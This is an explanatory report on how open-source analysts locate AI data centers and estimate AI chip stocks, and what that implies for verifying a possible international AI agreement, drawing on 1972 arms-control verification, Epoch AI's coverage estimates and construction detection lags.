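# Tracking AI data centers and chip shipments from open sources, and what it shows about states detecting undeclared AI clusters

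## What are national technical means, and what would they have to find?

The most capable AI models run on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, which companies house in data centers. These are industrial buildings with a heavy electrical supply and their own cooling plant. They are hard to hide from above, and building one generates permits, contracts and news stories. Researchers, journalists and campaign groups have used these records and satellite photographs to work out where the big sites are and how much computing they hold. Others track the processors themselves, including some that are smuggled past American export controls. All of this is open-source intelligence, which draws on material that anyone can get or buy.

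If states agreed to limit AI development, each would want to know whether the others were complying. A state that could not send inspectors would have to rely on its national technical means. These are its own ways of checking another state's compliance from outside that state's territory, mainly satellites and other remote sensing. The phrase became central to arms control in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their strategic weapons.

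### The treaties of 1972

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, allowed each side to deploy missiles that shoot down other missiles in two areas, with at most 100 launchers in each. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), often called SALT I after the talks that produced it, barred both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July. It also capped modern missile submarines at 44 for the United States and 62 for the Soviet Union.

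Neither agreement provided for inspectors. The United States had pressed for on-site inspection from 1946 until 1970, and the Soviet Union had usually dismissed it as an excuse for espionage, as Perry recounted in *The Faces of Verification* (1977). Instead, under an almost identical article in both texts, each party shall use the national technical means at its disposal, consistent with international law, and undertakes not to interfere with the other's. Each also undertakes not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", although neither has to change its current construction practices. The two governments set up a joint commission where either could ask the other to explain doubtful cases.

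The treaty texts do not define "national technical means". According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, the phrase was a euphemism for intelligence systems, chiefly photographic satellites, which both governments had flown for over a decade and neither discussed in public. Harris pointed out in *Breakout*, a draft report for the US arms control agency, that the ban on concealment covered only what would interfere with checking the treaties' limits, and left each side free to hide almost everything else. The American delegation was uneasy enough to state for the record, six days before the signing, that it cared particularly about how the ban applied to submarines during fitting out and berthing.

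Silos and submarines suited the arrangement because they are big and take a long time to build, in a small number of places. Satellite pictures were good enough to spot missile silos by 1961, according to *The technology of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Milburn and Watman (1979), in *SALT II*, described how analysts could see new silos under construction and constantly watch the submarine yards, counting the boats. By 1968 American analysts trusted their coverage enough to report that the Soviet Union had established no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year. This is much harder to establish than the existence of a new complex, because it requires usable pictures of everywhere one might be.

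The United States used CORONA satellites to photograph large areas coarsely, then GAMBIT satellites to take detailed pictures of a few chosen targets. It split the work this way because a sharper picture generally covers less ground. SIPRI calculated that a camera as good as the Hubble Space Telescope's, 200 km up, would capture a strip only 800 metres wide, and concluded that surveying a large territory with one would be impractical. Detailed pictures therefore depend on a cue, such as an announcement, a permit or a tip, that tells an analyst where to look.

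Other weapons were harder to monitor by satellite. Perry rated the ability of national technical means to distinguish multiple-warhead missiles from similar single-warhead ones as "nonexistent". Missiles on trucks or trains were a constant concern because they can move and need little site preparation. General Lew Allen, who oversaw several American satellite programs, warned in 1972 that an anti-missile interceptor disguised as an ordinary anti-aircraft missile would be very difficult to identify from photographs. During the negotiations, officers at the agency that ran the satellites complained of "patent optimism" about what their systems could verify.

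Satellites did well at checking the limits set in 1972, but that record somewhat overstates what they can do, since negotiators had chosen those limits partly because satellites could check them. Harris observed that negotiators drift toward constraints they can verify, even where other things matter more to the strategic balance. Anyone drafting an AI agreement would feel the same temptation to limit buildings and chips rather than what the chips are computing.

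### The AI version of the task

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, distinguish two violations that a state might want to detect: a data center that breaks the agreed limits, and a forbidden training run, which could take place inside a permitted data center. The first is more like a hidden missile silo. A state would be looking for an undeclared cluster, a large group of AI chips that another state or a company was required to report and did not. Such clusters are hypothetical for now, because no AI treaty yet requires these reports. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem, though. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that an early inspection system built around declared sites repeatedly failed to detect secret ones.

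A state facing this problem has to find the cluster and judge its size in time to respond. Size matters because an agreement would presumably allow small clusters, and because the right response to a violation depends on how large it is. Wasil and colleagues say the warning should come before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. Milburn and Watman had earlier set a similar standard for missiles, under which verification is adequate if the chance of timely discovery is high enough to deter a significant violation.

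Milburn and Watman backed this with a calculation. Suppose a new weapon passes through four stages that satellites and other sensors might notice (development, testing, production and deployment), and the United States has a 50 percent chance of noticing each. The chance that all four go unnoticed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. Roughly the same argument applies to a data center, where the builder must clear land, put up halls, connect power and bring in chips. But it treats the stages as independent, which overstates the chance of detection, because a state that hides one stage well will probably hide the next one well too. They could also count on a major weapons program taking at least ten years. Data centers come online in stages over months or years, according to *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's account of how it tracks the largest sites. An analyst who misses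 one stage therefore has much less time to catch a later one.

Perry questioned whether the prospect of eventual discovery does much to deter cheating. A weapon that is largely developed and partly deployed when the other side finds out may serve its owner about as well as one that stays secret. The same would be true of a cluster that had already finished training the model its owners wanted.

### What an AI data center consists of

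The main component of an AI cluster is the accelerator, or AI chip, which is a processor built for AI work. Examples include Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Huawei Ascend chips. Accelerators sit in servers alongside ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment, and the servers stand in racks. One widely used Nvidia system, the GB200 NVL72, combines 72 GPUs. The racks fill data halls, which are large, flat-roofed and often pale buildings that are easy to mistake for warehouses from above.

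Satellite photographs can show the equipment that powers and cools a data center, but not the chips inside. Analysts rely heavily on images of this equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what to look for.

The two main types of cooling equipment are chillers and cooling towers. Chillers are boxy units that remove heat from the cooling loop, and air-cooled chillers have grids of small fans. Cooling towers release heat from water-cooled systems into the atmosphere. They stand in clusters and have much larger circular fan openings. Most of a site's main features are recognisable at 50 cm per pixel, but recognising the small fans on chillers requires 30 cm or better.

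Grid power arrives through a substation, which steps the voltage down. The substation is usually an open gray lot of transformers and metal frames in the United States, but in China and the United Arab Emirates it may well be indoors. Some sites also generate their own power with on-site gas turbines, recognizable by their round exhaust stacks. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in regular rows along the halls and take over when the main supply fails. They are smaller than the turbines and, unlike the cooling units, have no visible fans.

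These patterns have many exceptions. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI estimates that one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW) because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings in cities and lack any clear signature.

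### Three measures of size

IT power is the electrical power that a data center can supply to its computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. In a hypothetical site with 50,000 accelerators, each drawing 1.8 kilowatts including its share of the surrounding server, the servers would need 90 MW. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for the other computing equipment that AI servers depend on, which would bring the site's IT power to about 103 MW.

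Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a facility's total power divided by the power for its computing equipment (its IT power). Companies usually report it as an average over time; Google's was 1.09 in 2025. Peak PUE is more useful for sizing a site. It divides the facility's total power capacity by its IT capacity, and it tends to be a little higher than the average because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest operators, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. The invented site would therefore need about 123 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2 and 144 MW at 1.4. An outsider who knew only that a facility could draw 144 MW would estimate its IT power at 120 MW using the lower ratio or 103 MW using the higher one.

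H100-equivalents, or H100e, measure a set of chips' computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it in 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet gives the H100 a peak of 3.958 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second, but that figure relies on a shortcut called sparsity, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs do not use. Without it, the peak is half as high, at 1.979 × 10¹⁵. If each of the 50,000 chips at the invented site performs 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total is 2.5 × 10²⁰, and dividing by the H100's figure gives about 126,000 H100e. This measure does not account for memory or the speed of the links between chips, both of which matter a good deal in practice.

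### Chip controls and the smuggling trade

Outsiders also track chips, because they are the one component that the United States has tried to keep from a rival. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling the most capable AI chips to China. A year later it tightened the performance limits, which Nvidia had met by modifying its chips, and extended the licensing to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China. The limits have changed several times since. Chinese buyers still wanted the best chips after the legal supply ended, so smugglers could expect a premium. A server with eight accelerators can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and fits on a pallet, and a reseller in a third country can order it openly before passing it on. Diversion occurs when chips leave the legal supply chain for a forbidden buyer. Outsiders try to measure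 it partly to judge whether the controls work, and partly because China's computing capacity can no longer be estimated from legal sales alone. Smuggled chips would also suit a state building an undeclared cluster, because nobody would have counted them.

### In what sense open-source tracking is a trial

Open-source analysts already do much of what a state looking for undeclared AI clusters would have to do. They look for the same buildings, infer power from the same cooling units and generators, and convert power into chips by the same arithmetic. The 30 cm images that Epoch AI now buys commercially are roughly at the coarser end of the range that Milburn and Watman gave for the best American spy satellites of 1979, a resolution approaching six inches to a foot. Where outsiders succeed with public material, a capable state could probably have succeeded with it too, and a state also has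 spies and intercepted communications.

Most of the data centers that open-source analysts track were not hidden, which is the main difference from a government's search for undeclared clusters. Epoch AI learns of data centers from company announcements, news outlets, existing databases and social media posts, then fills in the details from permits that builders must file with local authorities. It found a group of Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for example, after the *New York Times* alerted its analysts to them. The analysts read that the sites were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of that one county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings on it, and recognised the design from an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. A government looking for an undeclared cluster might have no such lead, and would then have to search a whole country,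 possibly for buildings that their owner had designed to look like something else.

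## How much of the world's AI computing have outside analysts located?

Few of the companies building large AI data centers try to hide them, yet analysts have tied less than half of the world's AI computing capacity to a known site. Epoch AI put the share at 46% on 3 December 2026, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value is between 30% and 79%. If a state used today's public figures to look for an undeclared cluster by working out which chips are missing, about half of the world's AI chips would already be unaccounted for.

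### The trackers

Epoch AI keeps two datasets. The older one, GPU clusters, lists more than 500 AI supercomputers and relies mainly on company disclosures and press reports. The newer one, announced in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), uses permits and satellite images to check each site's capacity and construction progress. The coverage figure refers to the newer dataset, which counts nearby buildings, usually within 10 km of each other, as one data center if they share a hardware owner or operator.

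SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, sells subscribers a detailed model of data center capacity, and Epoch AI draws on its published chip estimates. The Federation of American Scientists' satellite imagery study followed large sites as they grew. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab, publishes an atlas of American data centers based on OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit. The atlas covers data centers of every kind, so it is more useful for finding buildings than for counting accelerators. Academic researchers have compiled a dataset of data centers outside the United States. Epoch AI is the most useful source for this question because it publishes estimates of both the capacity at known sites and the world total.

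### From 13 sites to 99

The first release of Epoch AI's data center database, in November 2025, covered 13 U.S. sites with a total of about 2.5 million H100e. Chipmakers had by then delivered roughly 15 million H100e worldwide, so Epoch put the database's share at about 15%. By mid-September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 86 sites and 44% of the world's AI computing. It now lists 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts (GW).

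The rise from 15% to 46% somewhat overstates the progress. The first figure was a share of all chips delivered, while the latest is a share of chips deployed, which is a smaller total because new chips take time to install. Counting only deployed chips might have raised the November 2025 figure to around 20%. Even so, coverage more than doubled in a year when the world total was growing very fast.

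Progress has slowed since September. Epoch has added another 13 sites, as many as in its whole first release, but its coverage has risen by only two percentage points. One reason is that analysts generally look for the biggest sites first. The five largest now hold about 4.9 million H100e in total, and a typical new entry is much smaller. The other reason is that the world's installed total keeps growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the installed total is growing at a similar rate, it rose by about a fifth in the eleven weeks between the last two coverage estimates, and Epoch needed its located capacity to grow by about a quarter to gain those two points. Some of that growth would have come from chips added at known sites.

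### Counting the world's chips

Epoch AI calculates coverage by dividing the capacity it has located by an estimate of the world total. Nobody can count the world's AI chips directly, so Epoch AI estimates the total from what companies earn by selling them.

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter but does not consistently break it down by chip. Epoch uses executives' comments to investors to estimate how much revenue came from each chip model, then divides that by an estimated price. Epoch thinks H100s and the similar H200s sold for an average of $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024, so $28 billion of revenue could mean anywhere from 875,000 to 1.12 million chips.

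In one comparison with company figures, this method did fairly well for an outside estimate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, called Blackwell, by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for the older generation and 15% too low for the newer one.

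Analysts have less data on other chipmakers. Google does not publish the number of TPUs it buys, so Epoch starts from the AI revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Epoch subtracts networking products and sales to other customers, which leaves roughly $12 billion for Google in 2025. It then estimates the price of each TPU by adding a profit margin for Broadcom to the estimated production cost, which gives $9,800 to $14,700 for the TPU v7. For Huawei, Epoch mostly combines other analysts' estimates, and these can differ widely. The *Financial Times* put 2024 shipments of one Ascend model at 200,000, while SemiAnalysis and the brokerage Bernstein both put them at 450,000.

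The total comes to about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. It leaves out several smaller chip families, which Epoch believes make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It also includes retired chips, although these probably matter little because most chips are so new.

The share of AI computing that analysts have located depends partly on how many of the chips sold are running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were operating at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The evidence on installation times is thin. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of the year. If analysts had located 6 million H100e by then, their coverage would have been 38% with the shorter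 delay and 50% with the longer one.

### Why the range is so wide

The amount of computing located and the world total are both uncertain. According to Epoch AI, most of the ranges in the chip sales data extend by a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central figure. Epoch thinks there is an 80% chance that its estimate of a single site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Many of the errors in Epoch's estimates for the 99 sites are probably related, so they would cancel out less in the total than unrelated errors would. Epoch usually does not know which chips a site contains and infers them from what the owner has been buying. A mistake about one company's purchases would affect Epoch's estimates for all of that company's sites.

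As a rough calculation, if shared mistakes could put the located total off by a factor of 1.4, and the world total could be off by a factor of 1.5, the located share could be off by a factor of 2.1 in the worst case. Independent errors will seldom both be that large and push the share in the same direction, and combining them in the usual way gives a factor of about 1.7. Applied to the 46% estimate, that gives a range of 27% to 78%, very close to the published one. Epoch's calculation may weigh the errors differently, but ordinary errors would be enough to produce an interval this wide.

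The two totals are also not completely independent. Epoch bases its count of the chips owned by xAI, the company behind the Colossus data centers, on its analysis of those data centers, and its count of Amazon's chips partly on Amazon's sites. It tries to avoid circularity by using only the independent parts of its ownership data to work out what a site contains. Readers can learn little from the gap between the totals if one came from the other.

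### How large is the gap?

If coverage is between 30% and 79%, analysts have yet to locate between 21% and 70% of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's five largest sites average about 1.1 million H100e per gigawatt of IT power. Sites with older chips get less computing from each gigawatt, so the 15.7 GW in the database probably corresponds to about 15 million H100e. The largest data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million. The table holds the 15 million fixed and varies only the world total.

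| Coverage | World total (H100e) | Not located (H100e) | Equivalent number of Colossus 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 19 million | 4 million | 2.7 |
| 46% | 33 million | 18 million | 12 |
| 30% | 50 million | 35 million | 24 |

The top row almost certainly overstates coverage, because it implies a world total below the 20 million H100e that companies had already bought by the end of 2025. Coverage could be as high as 79% only if the known sites hold more than 15 million H100e, or if a surprising number of chips have not been installed. Even in that row, the unlocated chips could fill two more data centers as big as the largest one known.

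An undeclared cluster could matter even if it were much smaller than that. The leading data centers of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100e each. A cluster of that size would be 0.3% of a world total of 33 million.

### What nuclear inspectors do with missing material

Nuclear inspectors have long worked with gaps of this kind. In material accounting, they take the amount of plutonium or uranium a plant held at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is physically there at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". At plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder, it is rarely zero, because the instruments are imperfect and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors must therefore judge whether the difference is bigger than these causes can explain.

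This becomes difficult at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kg as the approximate amount from which someone might make a bomb. A thief or a government could therefore take enough for several bombs without the loss clearly standing out from measurement error, which is one reason inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

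A nuclear inspector has the operator's books and can measure what is in the building, but an outside analyst trying the same thing with AI chips has to estimate both sides of the account. The resulting error is many times larger than a cluster worth finding.

When analysts can't locate some of a company's estimated chips, the estimate may be too high. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It had located about 1 million at two large sites in Indiana and Mississippi, and estimated the rest from assumptions about those sites' share of the total. That left about 1.5 million unlocated. The following month Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", which left only about 400,000 unlocated. The other 1.1 million had probably never existed, and were in the estimate because the assumptions were wrong. They were equivalent to around 730,000 H100s, about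 one and a half times the capacity that Epoch AI gives for the largest data center in the world at the time. An analyst who treated unlocated chips as evidence of a secret site could have mistaken this error for a very large undeclared cluster.

### Innocent reasons for a gap

Better sales figures alone would not solve the problem. If analysts learned that exactly 18 million H100e were missing from their maps, a secret cluster of 1 million within that total would not be apparent, because they would have expected a large gap anyway. For the total to be evidence of cheating, they would need to know how much of the gap has an ordinary explanation, with a margin of error smaller than the cluster.

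Small sites could explain much of the gap. Epoch AI focuses mainly on the largest data centers and warns that those under 100 MW are harder to find and could together hold a lot of computing. At the density of the biggest sites, 100 MW of IT power supports around 110,000 H100e, so about 160 sites of that size would account for all 18 million. That number of sites is not implausible, since Epoch's older dataset has more than 500 clusters, though it goes back to 2019.

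Epoch also mostly leaves out data centers that began operating before 2024, and some large sites are missing because nobody has studied them yet. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, Epoch's analysts came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about. These sites were easy to find once the analysts had a reason to look there. There are probably more such sites in places where nobody has had a reason to look.

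Geography also suggests ordinary explanations for the gap. According to Epoch AI's import data, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Even if every site behind the 46% coverage figure were American, another 26% of the world's AI computing would be in the United States at places Epoch has not identified. On these central estimates, the United States has at least about half of the missing computing. Most of that is unlikely to be secret, because the country's construction records are unusually open and many local governments put building permits online.

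Analysts know less about the rest. China has received or made about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022, but only three of the 86 sites in the September database are Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of Epoch's data.

A hidden cluster might also fall outside the gap. The world total includes only chips whose sale left some trace in company accounts or analysts' estimates. It generally includes smuggled Nvidia chips, because Nvidia sold them to somebody. But a government that made chips in secret could fill a data center with them without changing either the estimated total or the estimated gap.

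Material accounting might work much better for chips if states had to declare them. Inspectors could count accelerators by serial number, which makes them more like sealed fuel assemblies than plutonium in a tank. With a complete register, even one missing chip would be a real discrepancy that its owner had to explain. Without a register, the method is more promising for tracking one buyer's chips than the whole world's, because there are fewer places they could be. Outside analysts have tried this with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought more Nvidia chips than the analysts could locate.

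## How soon after construction begins is a new AI data center found?

At most large sites with usable dates, the public learned of the new AI data center within about four months of the first visible ground work, and sometimes before any work began. The news nearly always came from the company, an official or a reporter, and satellite analysts then used it to find the buildings. No systematic study of these delays appears to exist, and the evidence comes from a handful of sites that were found, so it excludes any that went unnoticed.

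### How sites come to light

A developer leaves records well before it clears the land. It buys the site, asks a utility for power, negotiates taxes and applies for permits, and each step involves people who may talk about the project. Air-quality permits are especially useful because nearly every data center has diesel generators that need them. According to Epoch AI, an application can include the owner's name, the address, blueprints and the number of buildings planned.

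Epoch has also found data centers through sources other than the newspaper report that led it to Mississippi and its chance finds in Ohio. Its older dataset of GPU clusters already included the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses. It learned of another site, called Goodnight, from the data firm Aterio. Social media also helps, as Elon Musk has posted several times about xAI's two Colossus data centers in Memphis.

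Commercial directories such as Baxtel compile lists of sites from permits and news stories, though the Federation of American Scientists warns that their completeness and accuracy vary. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) started with Baxtel's addresses, placed each one on a rooftop and matched it to a building outline in OpenStreetMap. The researchers then checked high-resolution images to see whether each building could reasonably be a large data center. These checks catch wrong addresses but cannot find sites that Baxtel missed.

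Somebody had already disclosed most of the sites Epoch found, and Epoch's contribution was to locate them exactly and estimate their size. The title of 404 Media's article, *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, wrongly suggests a search for secret sites. Epoch expects to miss data centers so obscure that no news story, rumor or database mentions them.

### From a county to a building

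A press report that named Madison County narrowed the search for Amazon's Mississippi data centers to about 1,900 square kilometres, roughly one four-thousandth of the area of the contiguous United States.

Epoch's analysts then spotted cleared land in Google Earth and, when they zoomed in, found buildings that could have been data centers. Amazon's two sites in the area cover 1,700 acres, or about 7 square kilometres, according to Baxtel. Bare soil on that scale is easy to see even in the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel is 10 metres across.

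The buildings could also have been warehouses. Cooling units often distinguish a data center from a warehouse, but Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, so the analysts relied on the match with the company's buildings in Indiana. They also knew from the press report that Amazon was building somewhere in the county, so a close resemblance was enough to convince them. The resemblance would have been weaker evidence in a place where nobody had reported that Amazon was building.

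Epoch now estimates about 214,000 H100e at the site near Canton and, according to Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland*, another 171,000 at the second site. Amazon had announced both complexes in January 2024, and Baxtel's listing names each property, so the locations were not secret. The analysts showed that they could quickly find a building once they knew the county, but they did not have to find a data center that its owner had not disclosed.

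### Construction times and detection lags

How much a lag matters depends on how long the site takes to build. The Federation of American Scientists says data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. The sites that Epoch AI tracked in late 2025 took, or were projected to take, 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of total facility power. Sites start running well before they reach a gigawatt, because their buildings open one at a time. The first building at Abilene took about 16 months from land clearing to full operation, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

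xAI has been much faster, partly because it reuses buildings. It turned a former Electrolux factory into the first Colossus, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts less than four months between the first visible work and the first working chips. Colossus 2, which grew around an existing warehouse, took less than eight.

In the table, the last column divides the detection lag by the time from first ground work to first operation.

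| Site | First visible ground work | First public identification | First operation | Lag | Share of construction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI Colossus | 24 April 2024 | 5 June 2024 | 11 August 2024 | 6 weeks | 39% |
| xAI Colossus 2 | 28 February 2025 | March 2025 | about 19 October 2025 | up to 1 month | up to 13% |
| Stargate Abilene | 31 May 2024 | July 2024 | about 26 September 2025 | 1–2 months | 6–13% |
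| Amazon, Madison County (Canton) | 2 October 2023 | January 2024 | about 23 June 2025 | 3–4 months | 14–19% |
| Meta Prometheus, first buildings | 14 April 2022 | July 2025 | about 14 October 2025 | 39 months | 93% |
| Meta Prometheus, northern site | about 1 June 2025 | July 2025 | late November 2026 (forecast) | 1–2 months | 5–11% |
| Khazna, Ajman (UAE) | by 3 May 2024 | 15 October 2024 | December 2026 (planned) | at least 5 months | about 17% |
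| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | December 2024 (planned) | as work was about to begin | January 2028 (forecast) | about zero | about 0% |
| Applied Digital Delta Forge 1 | January 2026 | 22 January 2026 | mid-2027 (planned) | up to 3 weeks | up to 4% |

Ground-work dates are usually the most reliable. According to Epoch AI, low-resolution satellite images are available roughly every three days, although clouds can obscure them. But analysts usually get these dates from archived images after they have located a site. The dates therefore show when someone could have seen the clearing begin, and quite possibly no one was looking at the time.

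Operation dates are less certain. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, provided the power and cooling equipment is in place. The date for Madison County in Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* rests largely on this rule. Abilene's date has better support, because the developer, Crusoe, announced on 30 September 2025 that the first phase was live. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the start of that site's first cluster around 19 October, because the gas turbines were not fully connected in early September. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, relying on SemiAnalysis, had 200 MW running about a month before Epoch's date.

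Epoch's timelines do not record when outsiders first learned of each site, so for the first five sites the table uses the earliest prominent announcement. These announcements came from the Greater Memphis Chamber for both Colossus sites, the developers Crusoe and Lancium for Abilene, Amazon and Mississippi's governor for Madison County, and Mark Zuckerberg for Prometheus. Local people may have known sooner, in which case the true lags are shorter. The state agency Louisiana Economic Development announced Hyperion with site work due to start that December.

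Prometheus has by far the longest lag, even though Meta did not hide the construction. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* traces the first land clearing to April 2022, for two buildings in an Ohio business park. Nobody outside Meta could know then that the buildings would become part of a huge AI cluster, and Meta may well not have known either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. A government could exploit this by filling a known, ordinary data center with accelerators.

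The first Colossus presents a different difficulty, because the building already existed. The earliest change Epoch found in satellite images was a new road on the site, which anyone scanning Tennessee for new data centers would hardly have noticed. The local utility published a marked-up image of the site's substations on 9 July 2024, about a month before the first chips were running. The photograph itself was taken in April 2023, a year before the work began, so only the utility's labels revealed anything about xAI.

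Satellite images showed two fenced construction yards and some white storage units at Ajman more than five months before Khazna announced the project, but nothing about the yards indicated what would be built there. The project later fell behind schedule.

These lags are probably shorter than those of a typical data center, let alone a hidden one, because most of the sites are famous and their owners had reasons to publicize them, such as attracting investors or securing tax breaks. The table also omits sites that nobody has found yet, some of which may already have long lags.

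### Delta Forge 1

Applied Digital (2026), a Dallas firm that builds data centers and leases them to technology companies, tried to keep one site's location quiet for a while. On 22 January it announced that it had broken ground on Delta Forge 1, a 430 MW campus, but gave the location only as a "strategic southern U.S. market". According to Data Center International's *Applied Digital breaks ground on 430 MW ‘Delta Forge 1’ AI campus*, the company was partly reacting to local opposition to its earlier projects and wanted to give officials time to prepare for the attention.

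The secrecy had begun more than a year earlier, in December 2024, when officials at the state's economic development agency signed nondisclosure agreements with Applied Digital, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). At least five state senators and every member of the local board that negotiated the deal also signed. Such agreements are common. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and a research partner found them in at least 25 of the 31 Virginia data center projects they surveyed.

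The agreements kept most details private, but they did not hide the site for long. Residents of Boyce, a town of about 1,000 people in central Louisiana, began to hear rumors in late 2025. In December the company bought 672 acres nearby, and a local outlet, Cenla Update, reported the sale. Butler (2026), in *England negotiating with digital infrastructure firm*, reported in the Rapides Parish Journal that independent sources had identified the company as the developer of a "Project Lightning" on that land. The article appeared on the same day that Applied Digital withheld the location, and it gave the highway junction where the tract begins.

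Local government procedures had made the project hard to keep secret. That same day, the England Authority (2026), the parish's economic development district, introduced a resolution to create a special subdistrict for the site. The procedure required a newspaper notice describing the boundaries, then a public hearing in February. In mid-March, Lowe (2026) connected the land purchase, the subdistrict and Applied Digital's job listings in nearby Alexandria in *Could Rapides Parish be home to Louisiana’s next big data center project?* By 25 March, drivers on Interstate 49 could see a white construction tent and graded earth, according to the Rapides Parish Journal's *Construction at Boyce data center site along I-49* (2026).

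On 26 May, state officials confirmed that Delta Forge 1 was in Boyce (Muller, 2026, *$3.6 billion AI data center campus planned for Rapides Parish*). Local journalists had named the place 124 days earlier. None of the three earlier articles used the name Delta Forge, so a reader had to connect them with the company's announcement, but this was not difficult because the developer, timing and region all matched. If outsiders had needed to wait for the state's confirmation, the lag would have been about a quarter of the planned construction time instead of a few weeks at most.

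The result is encouraging for open-source analysts, but it depended on land records, public meetings and sources willing to talk. None of the articles relied on satellite images. A government building a secret cluster on its own land would not have to buy the tract or hold a hearing, and officials who disclosed the project would face more severe consequences than a lawsuit.

### Searching without a cue

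Most of these sites were found because someone supplied a cue, and there is little public evidence that anyone can find data centers by searching a whole region without one. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that ordinary satellite imagery is "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch", although it works well for following construction at known sites. Recent high-resolution images are expensive and harder to obtain than old ones, and a finished data center changes little from month to month. The buildings may also look too generic for an analyst to recognise unless they already know the location.

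The cost of searching images for a site depends heavily on how narrowly the cue locates it. Commercial images start at roughly $15 per square kilometre. At that price, detailed images of all of Madison County would cost about $29,000, while one set covering the contiguous United States would cost around $120 million and would soon be out of date. Applied Digital's announcement placed Delta Forge 1 somewhere in the South, which by the Census Bureau's definition covers more than 2 million square kilometres, about a thousand times the area of Madison County.

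A sensible search would therefore start with free, coarse images and buy detailed ones only for promising sites, much as CORONA and GAMBIT divided the work in the Cold War. Software can already help with the coarse stage. *Smartflow* (2025) describes a deep-learning model for finding heavy construction over broad areas. It lines up images of each region from several satellites, including free ones from Sentinel-2 and Landsat, compares samples from the beginning, middle and end of the period being studied, and outlines the areas where construction has taken place. In the examples shown, it also picked out land clearing, the earliest stage that a satellite is likely to reveal.

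The training data came from SMART, a program run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, so at least one government has been interested in this kind of search. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) uses the program's labelled construction sites and Sentinel-2 pictures to study whether a language model that accepts images can help interpret such detections.

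However, a system that finds heavy construction will also flag warehouses, factories and housing estates, so an analyst would have to sort through the false alarms. The Federation of American Scientists describes automatic detection of data centers as still mostly conceptual. It would need a large collection of training images and a reliable way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates detecting construction by satellite as highly feasible within a year, but also says that telling the buildings apart may be hard. It suggests that cooling equipment may be the key difference.

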